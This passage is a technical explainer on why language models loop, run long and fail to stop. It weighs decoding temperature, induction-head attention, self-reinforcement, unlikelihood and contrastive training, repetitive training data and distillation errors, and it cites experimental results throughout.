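With a gap of 5, the odds are about 1 in 150 at temperature 1, 1 in 22,000 at 0.5 and 1 in 72 billion at 0.2. If there is one such chance per token, a loop at 0.5 would probably break within a 30,000-token trace, but not within a 1,000-token answer. The temperature needed is roughly the gap divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens available. Real loops are harder to leave than this, because the gap widens as the loop continues before levelling off, and one unusual token doesn't guarantee an escape.

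A low loop rate doesn't prove that the text is good. Farid tried raising the temperature when a loop began, rolling the text back to where the loop started, and adjusting the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens by disabling the stop token. At temperature 1, texts written under most sampling rules ended in loops 95–100% of the time, as they did with greedy decoding. On eight of those models, DRY cut the rate to 27–38%, but a judge model's quality scores changed by at most 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Six newer models looped in 56–81% of texts under the same rules, which again suggests that the cause is in the weights.

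Very high temperatures can remove loops by making the text incoherent. In the same study, nucleus sampling typically kept 2 candidate tokens per step at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. At the higher temperature, coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fixed none of 100 real software issues, down from 36. A temperature sweep should therefore record accuracy alongside the loop rate, so that a setting that lowers both isn't mistaken for a fix.

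### Why decoding explains little of a verbose answer

The decoding method matters much less for verbosity than for repetition loops. The extra paragraphs in a verbose answer are fluent, each adds something new, and the model assigns them a reasonable probability, so there is no loop for a random token to break.

Temperature affects where an answer ends, but usually not by much. In the lease example, the stop token has a probability of 20% at temperature 1, 14.5% at 0.5 and 21.1% at 2. If these probabilities stayed the same after every sentence, the model would write on average about four more sentences at temperature 1, six at 0.5 and four at 2. Greedy decoding is the exception, because it never selects a stop token that always ranks second. A chat model's stop token normally becomes the most probable choice at some point, and a verbose model reaches that point late.

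Borisov and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the excess length of answers to requests for a single line of code still differed more than a hundredfold between models. Decoding is unlikely to explain so large a difference between models that use the same decoding rule.

Low temperature causes some overlong reasoning, but not all of it. Farid found that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, was most accurate on school mathematics problems at its developer's recommended temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, it kept rethinking the same step until it ran out of tokens. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), however, compared greedy decoding with recommended sampling for two small models in 12 test conditions. Sampling changed the share of outputs that hit the token limit by at most 2.3 percentage points in ten conditions and raised it by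 almost ten points in the other two.

Changing the decoding method can shorten a response regardless of what made it long. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) did this for distilled models by dividing the stop token's raw score by a number below 1. In the lease example, dividing by 0.8 would raise the stop token's probability from 20% to 31%. The model would finish sooner, but its weights would stay the same, so removing the adjustment would make it favour the longer response again.

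## Testing whether the architecture is the cause

If two models loop at different rates under the same decoding settings, the cause must be in the networks. It may be training or the *architecture*, the fixed design within which training sets the weights. Almost all the models described so far are Transformers, which are built around an operation called attention that makes it easy to copy earlier text. If attention alone made models loop, changing the training data or objective would help little, and the remedy would be a different architecture.

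The architecture is much less likely to be the cause of verbose answers and overlong reasoning, since Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions share a design but write at very different lengths.

### How attention copies earlier text

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and gives each of them a weight:

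weight of token i = exp(query · key i / √d) / sum over all tokens j of exp(query · key j / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted this way, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can continue a repeated passage. Suppose the model summarising a lease has written "The tenant must give two months' notice. The tenant", and treat each word as one token. The earlier head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "must" contains the information that it follows "tenant". At the second "tenant", the query of the later head, called an *induction head*, matches tokens that follow "tenant". This head gives most of its weight to "must" and raises the score of "must" as the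 next token. Once decoding picks "must", the same steps raise the score of "give", and so on through the sentence.

Induction heads can continue any sequence, even one made of random tokens, so they don't depend on having seen "tenant must" in training. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers and disabled a head in each of more than 50,000 tests. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text helped the model predict later tokens. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

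The strongest version of the architectural explanation is that models loop when nothing restrains this mechanism. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory in which induction heads come to outweigh all the other heads, so the copied token gets nearly all the probability. Transformers may also be biased towards loops more generally, since Pipis and colleagues found that small ones trained from scratch tended to repeat their own errors.

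But *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary attention heads become induction heads during standard training. The architecture makes this possible by providing at least two layers of attention, and likelihood training rewards it because real documents repeat names, phrases and quotations. Other parts of the network are involved too. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) located individual units linked to repetition in three models. In Gemma-2B they were concentrated in the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B the layers didn't match well.

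### Each copy makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that repetition makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the strength of this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a Transformer with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then gave it one sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability it assigned to each token in each copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

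One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities almost steadily until they levelled off. This happened even with strings such as "fría backed rounds Manganiello", though the probabilities rose faster and levelled off higher for ordinary sentences. The effect was strongest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce. The model is very unlikely to have learned to repeat itself by directly imitating its training text, because only about 0.02% of that text consisted of sentences repeated back to back.

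If the architecture forced this behaviour, further training could not reverse it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for 10,000 steps on an equal mix of ordinary text and artificial text in which one sentence repeated. The loss on the artificial text was lowest when the model made each token half as probable as in the previous copy. After this training, the probabilities fell rapidly with each copy. The share of duplicate sentences under greedy decoding dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly better. Duplicates were still more common than in human text (0.01%), and the researchers left open whether the architecture contributes to the remaining repetition.

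Pipis and colleagues trained small Transformers on an artificial task, writing walks through a simple graph in which a walk could return to its starting point and try again. When the training data contained no endless loops, the probability of another return stayed roughly constant, no matter how often the model had already returned. When just one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability rose towards 1 as the model kept returning. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models may learn this self-reinforcement in the same way, from the few pretraining documents that repeat a passage many times.

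### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute repetition to language itself. They use a simplified model in which each word depends only on the word before it. The probabilities of the words that can follow a given word add up to at most 1, but the probabilities leading into a word can add up to much more. If "of", "in" and "at" lead to "the" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, those three words alone give "the" an *inflow* of 1.5. After a high-inflow word appears, the text is likely to return to it soon, and each return can start the same phrase again.

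Let B be the table of next-word probabilities, leaving out the stop token, and let m be the average number of words that can follow a given word. The tendency to repeat is then

R = tr(B²)/m + tr(B⁴)/m² + tr(B⁶)/m³ + …

Here tr(B²) adds up, over all words, the probability of returning to the same word after two steps, which is enough for a one-word loop to run twice. The later terms do the same for longer loops. Greedy decoding allows only one successor per word, so m is 1, the later terms need not shrink, and R can grow without limit.

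Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, R stays below a limit that rises with inflow. A higher limit allows more repetition but doesn't guarantee it, so they also ran an experiment. They reduced inflow by merging frequent pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, then trained a Transformer of the same design on the merged text. Repeated snippets made up 29% of its output, compared with 32–41% for the usual sampling methods at similar levels of predictability.

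Later studies cast doubt on whether inflow was the reason. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training data worked about as well as merging all of them, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs didn't help. For each of 13 models, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared the inflow of the token the model most often ended up on with that of 50 equally common tokens. The token's inflow stood out in only one model.

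The simplified model also can't represent self-reinforcement. Each word in it depends only on the previous one, so the hundredth copy of a sentence is no more likely than the second. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real models by assuming that these differ from the simplified one by small random amounts that average zero, but self-reinforcement always pushes in the same direction. Their account could still help explain how a text first returns to an earlier phrase.

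### Numerical loops and statement loops

Reasoning models can also loop because they are stuck on a problem. Duan and colleagues, in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems to provoke loops, including square roots, long division, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. They prompted the models to write out every step, and counted *numerical loops*, in which digits repeat, separately from *statement loops*, in which sentences repeat. The table compares the percentage of responses with each kind of loop across related models. The models without reasoning training are instruction-tuned, except for the two Qwen3 base models.

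| Network | Numerical, without reasoning training | Numerical, with | Statement, without | Statement, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 16.9 | 2.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.9 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6 | 18.9 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 5.4 |

Numerical loops were common in every group. They typically began when a calculation produced a long run of repeating digits, such as 0.0000, which then filled the recent text. Statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. They often began when the model couldn't solve the problem and kept starting again with "But" or "Wait" instead of stopping. Pipis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this difference arises because reasoning models learn from traces full of restatement and backtracking, which other models see less of.

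Duan and colleagues found that the model's ideas began to repeat before its words did. They sorted its internal representations of sentences into 200 groups, and the sequence of groups began to cycle while the wording was still changing. A detector based on these representations caught 64–76% of statement loops before the text repeated, by an average of 36 to 51 sentences, but it also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. Attention may help explain this stage as well. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found some induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and others that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The idea that concept-copying heads cause repeated reasoning is still a conjecture.

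Once the wording repeats, the model's attention pattern can sustain the loop. Duan and colleagues found that attention was concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. As copies fill the recent text, they receive more attention, which makes another copy more likely. Attention weights alone can't prove this, because the loop might change the weights without being sustained by them.

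### Deleting the copies from memory

A stronger test is to intervene on attention while the model is writing. The software that runs a Transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that checks recent output for low variety, high compressibility and sustained high confidence. When the monitor detects a loop, the software deletes the stored entries for the repeated passage but keeps those for the first 32 tokens and a sample of the other earlier text. The weights don't change, and decoding remains greedy.

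The tests used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with prompts designed to cause loops and a limit of 2,500 tokens. The monitor reduced the share of outputs that looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%, and the average output from almost 2,500 tokens to about 1,400. An existing memory-saving method, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, raised the loop rate on one of the two sets of prompts from about 94% to almost 100%, as one would expect if attention to the copies sustains the loop.

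The loop rates may overstate the method's benefit, because the rule counted only outputs of at least 2,480 tokens as loops. A shorter output with a badly repetitive stretch would not have been counted. The method did reduce repetition, though, since the share of distinct tokens rose at least fourfold.

Deleting the copies shows that they help to sustain a loop, but it doesn't show that attention in particular is the cause. Any network that predicts from its own earlier output might recover if the repeated text were removed. Deletion also did little to stop new loops from starting. The software deleted text an average of 4.8 times per output, which suggests that the models kept returning to repetition. Some of the prompts encouraged repetition by telling the model to keep drafting, correcting and expanding its own text.

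### Comparing checkpoints that share a base model

A more direct test of the architecture is to run checkpoints that share an architecture and a base model on the same prompts with the same decoding settings. If their loop rates differ greatly, the architecture can't explain the difference. If they all loop at about the same rate, either the architecture or pretraining could be responsible, because the checkpoints share both.

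Pipis and colleagues also ran instruction-tuned relatives of their reasoning models on the AIME problems at temperature zero. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses. Phi-4 also barely looped, but Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by fine-tuning Phi-4 on reasoning traces, looped in 43%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, made by adding a short run of reinforcement learning, looped in 45%. In this family, then, the loops appeared during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed the rate little, though a longer run might have had a larger effect. Some instruction-tuned models did loop, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their reasoning counterparts looped more.

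The table of numerical and statement loops supports this result. In all five networks, statement loops were much more frequent after reasoning training, so the architecture can't account for the increase. Numerical loops changed less, which is more consistent with a cause that the versions before and after training share. But training can affect them too, since DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen3-8B had numerical loops in 9.1% of responses, about half the rate of Qwen's own version.

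These comparisons can mislead because reasoning models write many more tokens, which gives them more chances to loop. If every model had a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting a permanent loop at each token, about 2% of 1,000-token outputs and 33% of 20,000-token outputs would loop. Pipis and colleagues also set lower token limits for some instruction-tuned models (3,000 for the Qwen mathematics model and 14,000 for Phi-4) than for the reasoning models (30,000). However, they counted a loop in an instruction-tuned model after 10 repeats instead of 20, which should have made loops easier to find.

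A fairer way to compare the models is to split their outputs into stretches of, say, 1,000 tokens and calculate a loop rate for each stretch. This rate is the number of loops that begin in the stretch divided by the number of outputs that reached it without looping. If the gap between the models disappears when measured this way, reasoning training raised the overall loop rate mainly by making outputs longer.

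The models being compared also need to match in size, because smaller models generally looped more on the AIME problems and, as Xu, Wu and colleagues found, fell into loops sooner. *Circular Reasoning* found no overall correlation between size and looping, but the rate of statement loops fell with size in two groups of models. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1, that rate fell from 44.9% at 7 billion weights to 37.1% at 14 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. In Qwen3 it fell from 10.4% at 8 billion weights to 4.3% at 32 billion, while the rate of numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Larger models may get stuck on fewer problems or learn reasoning traces more accurately, which would reduce statement loops without preventing repeated digits.

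Reasoning training usually changes both the data and the objective, so even a well-matched comparison, such as that between the two Olmo 3 versions, doesn't show which part of training is responsible. Comparing the two Phi-4 reasoning models is more informative because one was made by training the other a little further.

Comparing architectures requires models with different designs trained on the same data. Vera Zúñiga compared models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two. Pythia-410M, a Transformer, ended up repeating one token forever in 46% of starts. Similarly sized versions of RWKV and Mamba, which are recurrent designs that carry a running summary of the text, did so in 1%. But GPT-Neo-125M, another Transformer, did so in only 5% of starts,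 compared with 43% for Pythia-160M. The split between models that often repeat and models that rarely do therefore doesn't match the split between Transformers and recurrent models.

These models also differed in other ways, including their training, and a two-token context is too short to show how they behave in long loops. Liquid AI's LFM2.5, which combines attention with convolution, also loops, and its developers reduced its loop rate through training alone.

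### What starts a loop and what sustains it

Different parts of the network seem to matter at different points in a loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of ordinary sentences, used greedy decoding and kept the outputs that looped. They then prompted the model with two copies of each repeated passage, so it had a pattern to copy from the start. For each attention head, they estimated how strongly it favoured continuing the loop over the most likely alternative.

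In the loops that arose naturally, most heads contributed to some degree. Two heads that were also active when the prompt contained copies peaked only around the second cycle, once the output contained enough repetition to copy. This suggests that a broad tendency across the network started the loop and copying heads then reinforced it. The evidence comes from estimates of each head's contribution in a fairly old model, and Mahaut and Franzon didn't disable the heads to confirm their role.

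Attention therefore explains how a loop continues better than it explains how one starts. It lets the model copy, and self-reinforcement makes each new copy more likely, though training can weaken or even reverse that effect. A loop can start because common phrases lead back to one another, because a calculation produces repeating digits, or because a reasoning model keeps retrying a failed step. The comparisons between related checkpoints suggest that training is the main reason reasoning models start statement loops so much more often.

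Someone diagnosing a looping model should look at the text before the first sentence that repeats word for word. For a reasoning model, this may mean checking the previous 50 sentences to see whether the model was already repeating the same idea in different words. If it was, the reasoning traces used in fine-tuning are a more promising place to look for the cause than the architecture.

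## Checking next-token training: repetition, copied reasoning and the stop token

Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation use different text but the same formula. This is the *likelihood loss*, also called cross-entropy, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

Each p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the training text. A token at 100% adds nothing to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 1% adds 4.61. The formula has no term for repetition or for the length of the model's later output. If next-token training causes one of the three faults, the reason must be something the formula leaves out, something in the text, or a mistake in how the software applies the formula.

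### The argument that the loss causes repetition

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the loss itself is a primary cause of repetition and points to two flaws in it.

The loss depends on the probability of the correct token, not on whether that token ranks first. If the training text in the lease example continues with "Rent", raising the probability of "Rent" from 25% to 39% lowers the loss at that position from 1.39 to 0.94. But greedy decoding still picks "The", which has a probability of 40%, and starts to copy the sentence.

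The other flaw is that the model is trained only to predict the next token of human text. When it writes, it continues its own text, so a poor token choice can leave it continuing a passage unlike any it was trained on.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue 50-word openings greedily for 100 words. In these continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. When the model instead predicted each next word of a human article, its top prediction had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

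This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between 62% and 49% could come entirely from taking the top prediction, even if the model's probabilities are correct. If a word from earlier in the text had a 60% chance of coming next at every position, a perfect model's top prediction would always be a repeat, while the real text would repeat only 60% of the time.

### Unlikelihood training

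A better test is to change the loss and see whether the repetition goes away. *Unlikelihood training* adds a penalty for giving probability to words that the text already contains:

loss at one position = −log p(actual next token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every earlier token c except the actual next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, an earlier token to which the model assigns a probability of 40% adds 0.51 to the loss, and one at 10% adds 0.11.

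This token-level version still trains only on human text. In the sequence-level version, the model greedily continues a passage, and the penalty applies to each token that is part of a repeated sequence in its continuation. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned for only 1,500 updates, using the sequence-level version for about half of them and the ordinary loss for the rest. The table gives the percentage of duplicate four-word sequences under two decoding methods. Perplexity measures how well each model predicts human text, and lower is better.

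| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

The third row is the most informative because sequence-level fine-tuning removed more than two thirds of the duplicates under greedy decoding, while the model predicted human text slightly better than before. The two models are almost equal on the measure that likelihood training optimises, yet one produces three times as many duplicates, so the likelihood loss does little to rule out repetition. This doesn't show that the loss produces repetition, but the objective still counts as a cause in the sense used here, because changing it reduced repetition while the architecture and decoding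 stayed the same. The same fine-tuning also cut duplicates in GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2%.

The results from human judges were less clear. Crowd workers preferred the best unlikelihood model to the likelihood model in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. When the likelihood model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the unlikelihood model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of researchers preferred it in 83%.

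Sequence-level unlikelihood training both adds a penalty and trains on the model's own text. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) replaced the penalty with reinforcement learning that rewarded greedy continuations for having few duplicates. On small GPT-2, this left 3.2% duplicates, against 5.6% for sequence-level unlikelihood, a difference within the spread between runs. Alternating the two methods brought the figure below 1%. Since two quite different formulas did about equally well, much of the benefit may come from scoring the model's own text.

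### The objection from irrelevant tokens

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that the unlikelihood penalty can raise the scores of tokens that are neither correct nor repeated. Ordinary likelihood training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all others.

The gradient shows when this happens. Suppose the penalty applies to one earlier token, with probability q, and α is 1. A training step then changes the raw score of an irrelevant token, with probability r, in proportion to

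−r × (1 − q / (1 − q))

At q = 0.2 the bracket is 0.75, so the irrelevant token's score falls, as it should. At q = 0.8 the bracket is −3, so the score rises. The sign changes at q = 0.5. When the model assigns a repeat a very high probability, which is when the penalty matters most, the training step therefore raises the score of every other token in the vocabulary, including "Purple". If the sum includes several earlier tokens, the penalty on one can also raise the score of another.

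Jiang and colleagues instead compare the correct token directly with each of the previous 60 tokens:

extra loss = log(1 + Σ exp(score of earlier token − score of correct token))

The contrastive loss formula doesn't include irrelevant tokens, so it doesn't change their scores. When GPT-2 small generated text with greedy decoding, 50.9% of four-token sequences were duplicates after ordinary training, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood training, 14.4% after unlikelihood training at both the token and sequence levels, and 0.8% after training with the contrastive loss. In human text, 1.1% were duplicates.

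The improvement came with worse predictions, mainly on short passages. Perplexity rose from 26.0 to 64.0 on passages of 50 tokens, but only from 18.0 to 18.7 on passages of 512 tokens. The model also repeated single words less often than people do (22% against 30%), so it had lost some normal repetition. The comparison may be unfair to unlikelihood training, because Jiang and colleagues had to run its sequence-level version at a tenth of the usual learning rate to keep the output from breaking down.

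### The argument that the data cause repetition

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li and colleagues) attributes repetition to the training text. The researchers sorted each of five datasets by how often its passages repeated a pair of words, divided it into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive greedy output, which amplified the repetition in the data more than tenfold. Repetitive passages may also differ from others in other ways, such as containing more lists, so this doesn't isolate repetition as the cause.

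The next experiment does so more directly. It kept the full text, the likelihood loss and greedy decoding, but during training it randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention, at a rate of 60%. The model then often had to predict the next word without seeing the earlier copies. A control run hid the same number of random tokens. On Wikipedia text, the results were:

| Training with the likelihood loss | Duplicate four-token sequences (%) | Perplexity |
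|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 32.6 | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 2.1 | 28.3 |
| Human text | 0.3 | – |

So a model can learn by plain likelihood training and still repeat itself very little, which contradicts the strongest version of Welleck and colleagues' claim. But perplexity rose by 29%, because the model also became worse at predicting repetition that belongs in the text. When the researchers classified 300 repeated word pairs, almost half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter were related to the topic, and about a quarter were phrases with few alternatives, such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made the model noticeably less likely to predict the later one only for the topic words. An article on generals will mention generals again, and the likelihood loss rewards a model for predicting that.

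The same study claims that earlier remedies worked because they, too, penalised repetition in the data, but its evidence is mixed. ScaleGrad, a method that penalises all words already in the text, had cut duplicates from 32.6% to 4.4%. Duplicates were 6.9% when the penalty was restricted to words that repeat, and 10.9% when it was restricted to the same number of random words. Targeting repeated words therefore helped, but the random version still achieved more than three quarters of ScaleGrad's original reduction.

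The two explanations are compatible. Real text repeats itself, so a model trained with the likelihood loss learns to predict repetition, and nothing in the loss stops repetition from building up when the model continues its own output. Someone with a looping model can change either the data or the loss, and the data are usually easier to change.

Repetition depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, 38.5% of the four-token sequences in text by Llama 2 7B were duplicates. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 8.9%. A set built from Wikipedia articles, with almost twice as much repetition, reduced it only to 36.8%, and a mixture of both reduced it to 32.3%. Adding repetitive examples therefore undid most of the gain, even though the Alpaca examples were still in the mixture. But the sets also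 differ in subject and style, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole difference. Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In the OPT family of open models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion weights, but fell little more from there to 66 billion.

### Copied reasoning and steps the student can't learn

Repeated phrases in the training data don't explain why a distilled reasoning model loops far more than its teacher, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did at temperature zero. Both models can fail on the same problem, and distillation trains the student only on the teacher's outputs. The student can write too much because it accurately copies a long-winded teacher or because it copies the teacher badly.

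Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result about bad copying. Suppose that at a certain kind of decision the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time, and 30% of the time goes back to restate something. The right step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the student cannot tell which problem needs which step. Going back is easy to learn because it is the same in every problem. If the five kinds of problem are equally common, the student's average loss is

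loss = −0.3 × log q(back) − 0.14 × [log q(step 1) + … + log q(step 5)]

where q is the student's probability and 0.14 is 0.7 divided by 5. A loss of this form is lowest when each probability equals its weight, so the student gives 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each step forward. The teacher's most probable choice is always to go forward. The student's is always to go back, and under greedy decoding it does so every time the same decision returns.

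Going back becomes the most likely choice when the student confuses three steps, because each step gets a probability of only 0.23. If it confused only two, each would get 0.35, and going back would be less likely than either. More training on the same examples won't help a student that still can't distinguish the steps, because these probabilities already give it the lowest likelihood loss it can reach.

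In real text, a step usually takes many tokens, and decoding chooses them one at a time. Pipis and colleagues show that the result also holds for the probability of a whole chunk of text. But if all five forward steps began with "So", that first token would get the full 0.7, and greedy decoding would take a forward step, though not necessarily a correct one. The result therefore describes a tendency to loop, which is stronger or weaker depending on how the alternatives are worded.

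#### The graph experiments

To test the idea, the researchers used the artificial task mentioned earlier, in which a small Transformer writes walks through a graph. Each walk begins at a start node, which leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At each node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice of branch is hard to learn, because the labels change in each graph and the model has to trace the right branch from a shuffled list of connections.

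With greedy decoding, the model kept moving between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of graphs, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. In a second version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches too. At temperature 1, the model trained on these walks escaped most loops, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and 72% reached the goal.

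Those two lengths help separate the two kinds of copying. A perfect learner's walks contain returns and detours because the training walks do, so 24.6 tokens is the length that comes from faithful copying. The other 42.8 come from errors in learning. A similar comparison works for a real student and its teacher at temperature 1. If both write traces of about the same length, the student has copied the teacher's habits, and only shorter or better-chosen training traces will help. If the student's traces are much longer, it has failed to learn something.

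A student model may fail because it is too small. On graphs with shorter branches, the 12-layer model learned the right branch and never looped under greedy decoding. On average, a two-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model 53 times.

#### Loops without a hard step

Loops also appeared when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version, each training walk took a random branch, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if that branch was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but slightly favoured some branches, and usually favoured the same ones after returning. On consecutive visits to the junction, its top choice was the same 80% of the time.

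The model's second choice, which greedy decoding never took, also stayed the same 60% of the time, so the model wasn't simply copying its last choice. Greedy decoding turned these small preferences into loops. The model visited its most-used branch almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of graphs.

Here, raising the temperature did fix the repetition. At temperatures above zero, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as long as the teacher's. The model also stopped revisiting branches, even under greedy decoding, when the training walks were slightly less likely (by 0.1) to return to a branch already tried.

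In the hard version of the task, the self-reinforcement described earlier appeared when just 0.1% of the training walks looped forever. In the version without exploration, these walks raised the average number of returns per walk at temperature 0.2 from 6 to 34 and halved accuracy from 20% to 10%. In the easier task, self-reinforcement appeared only when 1% of the walks looped, and the effect on accuracy at temperatures above zero was small.

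All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, the researchers had not specified which token was padding, the filler that makes short sequences as long as the others, so training did not mask it. After a reader pointed this out, they retrained the affected models. The correction changed some findings, including the strength of self-reinforcement in the task without a hard step, but not the main conclusions. It didn't affect the tests on real reasoning models.

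#### How well this fits real traces

The digit problem described earlier is a partial check. Pipis and colleagues cut the student's trace where it first reached a contradiction and sampled 50 continuations from each model. At temperature 0.7, the student corrected its mistake in 19 of them and the teacher in all 50. At temperature 1, the counts were 21 and 48. Raising the temperature barely helped the student, as expected if it gave too little probability to the correction.

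Still, this is one passage from one problem. In real text, nobody can list every possible next step and measure its probability, so the link between the graphs and actual reasoning remains a plausible analogy. It does explain both why students loop more than their teachers at low temperature and why they write longer traces at high temperature, two observations that other accounts don't connect.

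Distillation can therefore cause both loops and overlong reasoning, even when the teacher's traces are good. Reinforcement learning may have the same effect, because it also trains a model on selected attempts, which Pipis and colleagues suggest can be harder to learn than what the model would normally write.

### How a model learns to stop

Training applies the same loss to the stop token as to any other token. In an example answer of 300 tokens, including the stop token, the loss lowers the stop token's probability at the first 299 positions and raises it at the last.

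A model that ignored the text would learn a constant probability of stopping after each token, equal to the share of stop tokens in its training data. If half the examples lost their stop tokens, that probability would halve and the average answer would be twice as long. Real models use the text to predict where an answer is likely to end, but they can learn this only from examples that include stop tokens.

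Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found that small models learned to stop based partly on position in the sequence. They trained recurrent networks to write sequences of nested brackets, some networks with a stop token at the end of each training sequence and others without. They then tested how well each network closed brackets in sequences about ten times longer than any in training. The networks trained without stop tokens scored 0.86 to 0.98, and those trained with them scored 0.60 to 0.68. In the networks trained with stop tokens, the internal states were spread out by position in the sequence, and this pattern broke down beyond the training lengths.

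The models in these experiments mostly wrote too little, usually ending too early when a task needed a longer output than they had seen. But the bracket task resembles verbose fine-tuning data in one respect. A sequence could have ended at many points, wherever all its brackets were closed, but the training sequences were all long, so the stop token appeared only after a long stretch. A simple classifier could identify the possible endings from the network's internal states with at least 90% accuracy, even on the longer sequences, but nothing in training had linked this information to the stop token.

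Fine-tuning a chat model on four-paragraph answers to one-line questions could have a similar effect. If the first sentence of each example already answers the question, the loss lowers the stop token's probability right after that sentence, and the model would learn to keep writing after it has answered. Newman and colleagues didn't test this, and their results were less consistent for translation than for artificial languages.

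### Models that never stop

A model can also fail to stop even when every training example ends. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this is possible under most common decoding methods. In a typical network, the stop token's probability never falls below some small minimum *m*. When each token is sampled from the whole vocabulary, the chance that the text is still going after *t* tokens is at most (1 − m)^t, which approaches zero as *t* grows. But greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling discard unlikely tokens at every step. If the stop token is always among those discarded, the text never ends.

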